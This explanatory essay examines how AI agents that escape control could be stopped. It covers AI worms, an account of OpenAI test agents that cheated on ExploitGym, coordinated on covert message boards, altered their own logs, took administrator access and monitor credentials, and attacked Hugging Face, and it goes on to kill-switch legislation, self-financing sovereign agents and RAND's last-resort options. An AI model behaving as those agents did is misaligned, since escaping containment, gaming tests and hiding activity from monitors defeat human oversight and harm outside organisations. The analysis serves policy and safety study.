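Safeguards inside the model are less promising. Canal says nobody has found a robust way to keep an open-weight model from acting as a worm. In tests with the nonprofit FAR.AI, his company found that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

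Zhou and Freeman also want people to "prepare to deal with a world where [AI worms] are here to stay". They think slow worms would be an early sign of faster ones that could enter better-protected machines or steal access to hosted models. Even a weak worm could plausibly survive for a long time on cheap household devices. Some of the companies that made these devices have gone out of business and can't issue a fix, so the vulnerable devices will disappear only as their owners replace them.

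## The Hugging Face attack and the switching off of hosted models

Nobody could switch off a worm that carried its own model weights between household devices. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were much easier to stop, because their models ran on OpenAI's own computers. Even so, OpenAI didn't begin stopping them until 19 July, more than eight days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers.

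### The warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

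Many of the test's tasks may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had missed several warnings in the preceding weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported:

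- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the software store, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the store, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

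The decision on 27 June is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an off switch. OpenAI had noticed the activity, knew which test it came from and could have stopped that test without cutting off any customers. The staff on call did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the test.

Rebuilding the store erased the agents' messages, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Erasing the messages also could not undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI notes that the model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, and that this training had rewarded some unauthorised communication.

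### From the attack to the shutdown

All times are in UTC.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 4:38 am | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 1:30 am | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
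| 19 July, 12:03 pm | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 5:37 pm | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers its agents' part in the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its part public |
| 23 July | Staff report the research model and its close relatives shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model and of models derived from it |
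| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version |

Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. All 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators had gone by then. The investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of their computing budgets. OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone stopping them on purpose, so the largest drop in the attack may have been luck.

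Hugging Face dealt with the remaining agents without controlling the model. It revoked the stolen keys and asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's environment they were using as a base. One agent then told the others on the message board that its key no longer worked. Another treated the errors as a sign of an overloaded server and waited.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists two possibilities, a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, but they could not have asked a developer to switch the model off without knowing whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

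The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's research systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those keys. Its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI began stopping the runs about 205 hours after data was first extracted. The alert came at 199 hours, so using an instant off switch at that point would have shortened the delay by less than 3%. Stopping the test after the June alert would probably have helped far more.

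OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' written reasoning. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. This clearly improves on the June decision, because staff are now expected to pause when in doubt. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

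Future agents may be harder to notice. In July, agents altered the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but only in small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The two findings may concern different records. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly "the last one we get".

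### Shutting down every version

OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the research model, but it took ten days after the alert to shut down the last version it identified. That version was a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, and it was handling little traffic. A developer may have many of these copies, as well as other models trained from them. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests across the company by type, agent or task, which suggests it had nothing equivalent in July.

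OpenAI recalled the model by moving the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removing the copies it found elsewhere in its research systems. It kept the weights, so it could run the model again.

Stopping the original agents also did not make OpenAI's own systems safe. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

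On 19 July, the agents also obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that they used these to interfere with the tool. But the Toronto team's rule for its worm was that safeguards must be kept where the agent cannot access them, and this applies to alarms and off switches too.

### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

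OpenAI's report describes no theft of weights, though it does not explicitly rule one out. It lists other things the agents took from Hugging Face, including credentials, private data and four private code repositories. The agents ran commands on outside machines while their models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the events it describes were not self-replication.

The agents also had no obvious use for another copy of their model. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out.

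This is fairly good but indirect evidence that the weights stayed where they were. Agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, so a plain statement that no weights had left would have been useful. If a copy had left, shutting down the model at OpenAI would not have stopped that copy.

### What remained on other people's systems

Switching off a hosted model stops it from making further decisions, but it does not remove the programs and files that its agents have put elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face left several kinds:

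- Control programs on Hugging Face's data-processing machines kept checking for new orders. Agents had run code on 41 of the units that process datasets, and Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines.
- Stolen keys worked until Hugging Face or another issuer revoked them.
- An account at a storage company held tools, credentials and data that agents had put there. OpenAI began preserving and removing the files that were publicly accessible.
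- Agents had copied some private data into public datasets. Deleting those datasets would not recover any copies that other people had downloaded.

The damage to customers was fairly limited. According to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the security tests.

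One of Anthropic's incidents illustrates the same problem on a smaller scale. During a misconfigured security test, its model Mythos 5 produced a malicious package for PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the package ran on 15 outside systems. Ending the test could not remove the package, which was an ordinary program that could run without Mythos 5. Deleting it from PyPI would prevent new downloads, but somebody would still have to clean each machine where it was installed.

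A complete cleanup is realistic with so few machines. If defenders had an independent 99% chance of finding each of 15 installations, they would have an 86% chance of finding them all.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government showed that it could get hosted models switched off. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, going offline. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the government had concluded that the models' safeguards were not good enough to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents.

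The Council on Foreign Relations described the directive as an order to cut off foreign nationals, which is narrower than a complete shutdown. Anthropic probably cut off everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. If so, it was better able to shut down a model for everyone than for selected users.

The suspension was about as simple as a recall can be. The government dealt with one company and did not need to find any copies. The suspension was also reversible, because Anthropic kept the weights and could restore access by accepting requests again.

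But the suspension is a poor guide to stopping agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The Commerce Department knew about Fable 5 because Anthropic had announced it and was selling access. Only a small number of OpenAI staff had access to the company's research model, so a regulator would have had little reason to order it shut down before the attack.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu says Washington had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument", the export control directive. He objects that it defined no risk thresholds and offered no options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a procedure, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

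The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

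Four kinds of event would count as covered incidents:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

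The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether such an incident had occurred, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which the government would check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days of defiance could cost the smallest company covered as much as its qualifying revenue for a year.

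On 6 August Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill "this year" and argued that hacks by closed models made it more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Testing the bill against the attack

The draft AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part, so it is very unlikely to have been written with this attack in mind. Supporters nonetheless presented the bill as timely. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, an endorsement from an advocacy group, says that it follows "on the heels" of the incident.

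That probably explains the bill's most awkward gap, which is that it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents reached other people's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The bill should settle this, since tests with reduced safeguards are an obvious place for something to go wrong.

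The bill covers companies based on technology that they offer to others and earn money from, and OpenAI did neither with its internal research model. The company's commercial models would presumably bring it under the law, but it is unclear whether an order could then apply to an unreleased model.

Even without these gaps, the bill's deadlines would not have helped much. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the activity of 27 June as a covered incident, they could have waited until 12 July to report it, by which time the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". From 11 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it needed to, and giving a government department the same power would not have alerted either of them.

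The requirement to maintain a working switch might have been more useful, because it could have led OpenAI to build its company-wide shutdown tool before July and perhaps to keep a better inventory of its models. But this would have helped mostly after 20 July, by making the shutdown faster and more complete.

Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used to convict Robert Morris, whose worm was also an experiment that escaped. But Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to leave the test. The threat of prosecution might make companies more careful about containment, though it could also discourage them from sharing what they find after an incident.

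### The European power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. This power is closer than the American bill to the product recall that Gary Marcus wants. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

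The Commission can ask for information and evaluate a model before it acts. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers to reduce the risk, and can make those commitments binding. These steps guard against hasty decisions and suit a model with a persistent fault, but not an attack that spread from one compromised unit to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026, too late to use against the July attack. They would have been little help anyway. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which seems to describe the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but withdrawing it from European customers would not have stopped a test inside OpenAI.

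### Objections to a government switch

If a government shuts down a model, customers who depend on it may suffer. Under the bill, the authorities would consider slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving important services to an earlier version before shutting the model down. They would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. This approach works well if the fault is confined to one ability or version, but less well if the earlier version has the same fault.

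Customers can also prepare a replacement for a hosted model. After hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure. The obvious choice is an open-weight model, which no developer can switch off, so frequent or unpredictable shutdowns would give customers a reason to move to models that are harder to recall.

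Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because the June directive was aimed at them. Under the bill, a hospital in another country would at best receive a notice that its model was about to stop. Only the company that received the order could ask for reconsideration or go to court. A national shutdown power also doesn't reach developers in other countries. Schneier suggests that an attack on Hugging Face by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In that case, an American shutdown order would have had little effect without China's cooperation.

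An official might also shut down a model by mistake, or to punish a company. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario makes this easier, because many ordinary malfunctions involve a system pursuing something its developer did not intend. The bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it lets the company appeal to a federal court.

Those protections would work slowly. An order stays in force while the company contests it. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the first ruling, which would come from the official who ordered it. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for an order. Supporters can fairly reply that the government can already shut down a model with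 less procedure, as the June directive shows. But the bill would not repeal the export control powers, so a government that found the new procedure inconvenient might still use those powers instead.

The objections are strongest against shutting down a model with millions of users on uncertain evidence, and weak against stopping an internal test, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and a few days' work. OpenAI let its test run in June even though stopping it risked only that smaller loss.

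## Agents that pay for their own servers

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because their models ran on its own computers. An agent that earned money and rented its own servers would be a customer of several companies, and the person who started it might have no way to stop it. But unlike a worm on hijacked household devices, it would have to keep paying its bills, and any company it depended on could refuse to serve it.

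### The warning about "sovereign agents"

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls such systems sovereign agents. Its report on them drew press coverage in early November 2026, including Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026). According to Hermes' *Guilty On Two Counts* (2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI, the report describes agents outside human control that "pursue open-ended, evolving survival".

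The report's author, Ben Hayum, contrasts them with "persistent agents", his term for those that broke out of security tests in the summer of 2026 and attacked real organisations. A sovereign agent would aim to survive indefinitely. It would obtain computing power, copy itself across networks and resist attempts to stop it. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian account of the report, gives three ways in which one could arise:

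- somebody tells an agent to survive;
- somebody gives it a task so long or difficult that it never finishes;
- the agent concludes that staying in operation is the best way to do its task.

A badly chosen task might therefore be enough, even if nobody wanted a sovereign agent.

Hayum warns that nobody could stop such agents if they built resilient, decentralised infrastructure that could not be traced, and that they might then attack critical infrastructure or train more capable successors. Agents with resilient, untraceable infrastructure would be unstoppable almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether they could build and pay for it.

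The evidence that agents can pay for their own servers is thin. Hayum points to Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have made an AI that could support itself financially, reproduce and evolve without human help. He acknowledges that agents had limited abilities at the time but says they have improved considerably since. The developers' claim is only weak evidence that they succeeded, though the project is a good sign that some people want to build sovereign agents.

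In November 2024, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents multiply by buying computing power with money they have made, for example through online fraud. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but it was analyzing a hypothetical scenario and had not observed a real case.

CNAS makes eight recommendations. Digi24 and a Serbian account, Novosti's *NAJNOVIJI IZVEŠTAJ*, report most of them. CNAS recommends that AI developers and government agencies test whether agents can become sovereign and study them in secure environments. It also recommends a group drawn from government and industry to work on the problem, and new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. Anyone who released a sovereign agent would be liable for the harm it did. The United States would lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight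 models.

Limits on open-weight models would come too late for weights that people have already downloaded. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary that treats self-sovereign AI as inevitable, argues that banning open models would not solve the problem and that defenders may need more of them. The case for limiting future models is stronger, because an agent can run only the models it can get.

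### What the agent has to buy

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such an agent might work. It describes a path with four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by closing its account. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs but still runs in one place, so the host can shut it down however much money it has. At the third, it rents more servers and starts copies there. At the fourth, it also changes its methods when prices, rules or defences change.

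An agent can reach the second level only if its expected income at least equals its costs, including the model, other online services, the server, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also cite a model whose maker says it costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. These figures come from different systems, but an agent with that income and that model cost would have only about $32 a week left for everything else.

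The agent has to obtain each of the following from somebody, and that gives others a chance to stop it.

| Need | Who could withdraw it | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Freelance marketplaces, advertisers and publishing sites | They have to recognise that the account belongs to an agent |
| A way to pay | Banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges | Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself |
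| A host | The cloud or hosting company | There may be copies with other companies |
| A model | The provider, if it is a hosted model | The agent may run an open-weight model instead |
| A web address | The registrar that sold the address | This matters only if customers or copies use the address |

Cutting off the host or a hosted model works immediately, while cutting off income takes longer because the agent can keep paying its bills from savings. With $1,000 saved and costs of $1 an hour, it could continue for about six weeks.

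The agent's suppliers don't have to coordinate to disrupt it. If four of them each had an independent 10% chance of dropping the agent in a given month, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. The agent would then have to find a replacement before its work stopped. Qu and colleagues note that outsiders could also trick it into transferring its funds.

They say a population of agents persists if new copies appear faster than others remove them (*b* > *d* in the earlier arithmetic). But an agent that pays for its own servers can copy itself only as fast as it can save money. Suppose each copy earns $4 a day after expenses and needs $100 to rent another server and give the new copy a starting balance. Each copy could then afford to make another every 25 days, and the population would shrink if hosting companies closed more than 4% of the running copies each day. Quarantine by internet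 providers removed Mirai infections at about four times that rate.

An agent that made a profit of $100 a day, however, could afford a new copy daily. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift into spam, phishing or other crimes because they pay better, even if its developer intended nothing illegal. Victims of crime complain, so the fastest-growing agents would probably be easier to notice than those that write blog posts.

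If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can stop them from renting more servers by withdrawing the money, but nobody can do this if each copy has its own wallet. In a third arrangement, each copy has its own wallet but sends part of its profit to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the shared wallet and the profit-sharing arrangement to appear first. If they are right, most early agents of this kind will have an owner who profits from them, and investigators can try to find that person by tracing the money.

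### Joseph's test applied to three servers

Joshua Joseph's three requirements for a shutdown are tracing the harm, finding the hardware and the person responsible, and forcing the hardware off. How hard they are to meet depends on where the agent rents its server.

**Domestic servers.** Suppose an agent on a server in Virginia sends fraudulent invoices to American companies. The victims' records may show the server's IP address, and public registers show which hosting company holds that address. The hosting company can identify the machine and disconnect it under its terms of service, or a court can order the company to do so. The company doesn't need to know the customer's real name, or even that the customer is an AI agent. Hugging Face likewise locked out its attackers before it knew whose model they were using.

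Joseph's test is therefore stricter than necessary for stopping one machine. But a hosting company that doesn't trace the fraud to an AI agent may think it has removed a human fraudster, and would then have no reason to warn other companies to look for copies. Finding the person responsible also matters, because that person may be able to name the other servers or may start the agent again.

If the agent rents from a company in another country, the victims can usually identify the host in the same way, but forcing it to act is harder. The host may respond to a complaint, since few companies want to keep a customer who commits fraud. If it refuses, American authorities have to ask the local government for help, and the PlugX campaign showed that few governments may act.

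If each copy makes another every 25 days, one agent could become about a dozen during a three-month wait. American network operators could block the server's traffic in the meantime, which would protect their own customers but leave the agent running. If the agent used an American company's hosted model, that company could stop it without help from abroad.

Some decentralised networks let many owners rent out computing power through shared software, often for cryptocurrency. An agent's work might be spread over machines owned by strangers in several countries. In his Harvard Magazine interview, Joseph calls it a "big assumption" that an agent runs in a single, central location, and lists decentralised platforms with no responsible party among the places where a shutdown would fail. Each owner can switch off their own machine, but nobody can order all of them to do so at once.

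Investigators should check how decentralised a network really is before giving up. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies combine, that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". If one company maintains the software, matches customers with machines or handles the payments, a court may be able to order it to refuse to serve the agent.

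Joseph's requirements apply to forcing hardware to shut down, and a decentralised network can prevent all three from being met. Some ways of stopping an agent that has to buy what it needs don't depend on those requirements. A model provider can close the agent's account, and a marketplace can ban it from selling, without knowing where its server is. An agent on a decentralised network is hardest to stop when it also runs an open-weight model and both earns and spends cryptocurrency, because it then doesn't need the companies that could most easily refuse to deal with it.

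### What exists and what is conjecture

Parts of the idea already exist. Agents can hold cryptocurrency, and some model services and cloud companies accept it as payment. Google and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase have developed systems that let software make payments by itself. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete with one another. EigenCloud's *Sovra* presents an AI cartoonist that the company says earns money for its own survival. EigenCloud promotes such agents as investments, so it has a reason to make them sound independent.

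Qu and colleagues say that most existing cryptocurrency agents depend on one source of income, typically issuing a novelty currency, which makes them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules. They also acknowledge that tests of whether agents can cover their own costs mostly use isolated tasks. A business has to find customers, meet deadlines and keep its accounts open for months.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were further from sovereignty than much of the coverage suggested. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power; others paid for every machine they used.

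ITWeb nevertheless argues that the gap between such agents and sovereign ones is "procurement, not research", since anyone can now buy each missing part. The parts are for sale, but ITWeb understates how hard it is to make them work together. Air and colleagues' agents often broke into a machine but failed to install a working copy, and an agent that must also make a profit has more ways to fail. However, newer models quickly got better at copying themselves, and they could improve as quickly at earning money.

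Allen and colleagues are more cautious. They list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers that could come from combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems, but they don't claim that such agents exist, and they leave the question of which of these threats are realistic to further research. They also say that rigorous comparisons have yet to show where decentralised AI services can compete with centralised ones on cost. Higher costs would be a problem for an agent with small profits. If the blogging agent's costs were $168 a week, a 20% increase would wipe out its surplus.

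An agent therefore now seems able to pay for a server and a hosted model out of its own earnings, at least for a while. It is still conjecture that one could support a growing number of copies for months while companies tried to remove them.

### Checking who rents the server

One remedy is to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for the foreign customers of American cloud companies. An agent has no identity documents, so it would either fail the check or need a person to open the account. If a person opened it, investigators could question that person, which would help with the part of Joseph's test that is hardest to meet when a server is anonymous.

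Cost is one objection. A large cloud company can spread the expense over many customers, but a small host that rents out servers for a few dollars a month might spend more on the check than it earns from a customer in the first month. Governments could limit the requirement to customers who rent graphics processors. That would cover agents that run their own large models but miss agents that use a hosted model, because those need only a small, cheap server. It would make more sense for the model provider to check those agents.

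Privacy is a more serious objection. Some people have good reasons to rent a server anonymously, such as running a website that criticises their government. Companies would also have to protect large collections of identity documents from thieves. They could reduce this risk by accepting a digitally signed credential that confirms a fact about the customer, instead of keeping a copy of the customer's passport. Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU* describes similar credentials for showing that somebody may act on another's behalf.

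Identity checks may not work well for companies, which rent many of the world's servers. At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated existing systems as strong at confirming the identity of a person who approves an action, but weak at proving that someone is authorized to represent a company. Systems for checking whether a specific action is within an agent's authority were still "to be built".

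Knowing who opened an account also doesn't reveal which agent is using it. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST published principles under which every agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that agents often work under shared or borrowed credentials and that current standards do not yet fully meet the principles. Such identities would help with agents run by cooperative businesses. But someone who wants to release an agent with no owner won't register it, so the system would stop that agent only if hosts and payment firms refused unregistered ones.

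The remaining objection is that a national rule doesn't bind hosts in other countries, and a decentralised network may have nobody to carry out the check. Qu and colleagues suggest other measures, such as watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, adding costs for fully automated customers and requiring human confirmation for sensitive actions. But they think central control can only make self-sovereign agents rarer, not prevent them altogether.

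Reducing the number of hosts that accept anonymous customers is worthwhile even though some would probably survive, because each agent has to earn enough to pay for its servers. If most reputable hosts refused anonymous customers, the rest could charge more, and an agent that was just breaking even would run out of money without anyone having to find it.

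## RAND's emergency options against an AI spread across the world

Once an AI has taken over machines in many countries, refusing to rent servers to anonymous customers would do nothing to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three last resorts for that situation: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one. He concludes that none is likely to work reliably and that the first two would do enormous harm.

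Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at the US research organisation RAND, said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people kept proposing "wild options" without considering whether they would work or whether they would cause as many problems as they solved.

### Which options the paper covers

Vermeer chose options that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people's well-being and to the survival of the US government. He also assumes that it can act on physical systems as well as computers and keep running without human maintenance. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents fits that description.

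He does not assess local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to a data centre, or ways to deter or persuade the AI. He also excludes missile strikes and microwave weapons because they would be difficult to use on a global scale. His poor verdict on the three global options does not apply to the local and nontechnical measures, which he thinks are probably critical to any overall strategy.

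### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and other conductors. The pulse's electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, possibly enough to ruin the small components connected to it. Longer cables pick up more energy.

One nuclear explosion could send an electromagnetic pulse over more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. A more powerful warhead would hardly help, because the field strength levels off. Vermeer estimates that covering the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let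 the atmosphere recover, and he does not know how long that takes.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce the field tenfold, so the antenna inside would receive 50 volts instead of 500. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Nobody could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

Vermeer says the plan makes sense only if four things are true:

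- the pulse damages enough of the electronics that the AI needs;
- the United States has enough suitable warheads and missiles;
- the damage hinders the AI more than it hinders people's efforts to survive and fight back;
- other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The last is the most alarming, because other countries would see what looks exactly like a nuclear first strike.

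The third condition also looks hard to meet. Vermeer expects large computing facilities to be fairly well shielded, so the pulse might do more damage in ordinary homes than in the data centres where a powerful AI would probably run. The pulse could still cut off the AI's electricity by damaging the power grid, but people would lose power too. A copy of the weights on an unplugged drive would probably survive, since the drive has no long cable to pick up the pulse. Anyone who restored the power could then restart the AI from that copy.

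Vermeer suggests that if the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, they could cut the power to those centres instead. That would have much the same effect without nuclear explosions.

### Three ways to shut down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI's copies from reaching new machines and coordinating with one another. The United States could try to disrupt the internet's traffic routing, domain name lookups, or physical connections.

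The internet consists of many separately run networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. A small group of very large networks, known as Tier 1 providers, links most of the others. If all the Tier 1 providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to control almost all of these providers at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Nobody publishes a complete list of them. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically.

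Vermeer considers the domain name system an easier target. It translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses, and 12 organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it. Nine of the organisations are headquartered in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store recent answers. Most lookups would fail only after about a day.

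An AI might also bypass the naming system by using numeric addresses directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem". The Conficker C worm could already pass updates between infected machines without looking up a name.

The physical connections are the hardest to remove. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchanges, and undersea cables carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. More than 600 of these cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through over satellites, smaller exchanges and large companies' private links. Vermeer thinks that disconnecting everything in time to matter would be "physically impossible", and that even a partial attempt would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

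All three methods would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the industrial systems that run power and water supplies. None would remove the AI from any machine, so people would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate the work. Sites that turned off email during the Morris worm outbreak cut themselves off from the instructions for removing it, and police needed the internet to send their uninstaller to computers infected with Emotet.

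A shutdown's effect would also depend on where the AI's model was running. An agent that uses a hosted model would stop working as soon as it lost its connection, but the model's provider could stop it without a shutdown. A model split among boxes in different homes would stop too. A copy that had all its weights on one machine would keep running and could start spreading again when the internet came back. A shutdown would therefore work best against agents that defenders could stop with much less harm.

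### A network without a central switch

The internet's designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Traffic can take many routes, and no single organisation controls them all. This makes the internet hard to shut down deliberately, but also hard for an AI to take over completely.

Columbia professor Vishal Misra said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet's millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. "That diversity is a defense," he said, because an attacker would find no master switch and would have to break into many different systems. He added that this design protects the network whether the attacker is a person or a model.

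Diversity among computers protects very well against a program with one way of spreading, such as WannaCry, which could infect only Windows computers. It protects less well against a worm that varies its attacks, as the Toronto worm did on its mixed test network.

A diversity of devices can also slow a recall. If a worm has spread to routers, cameras and computers from dozens of manufacturers, each manufacturer has to supply its own fix. A worm can do serious damage without controlling every device. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster".

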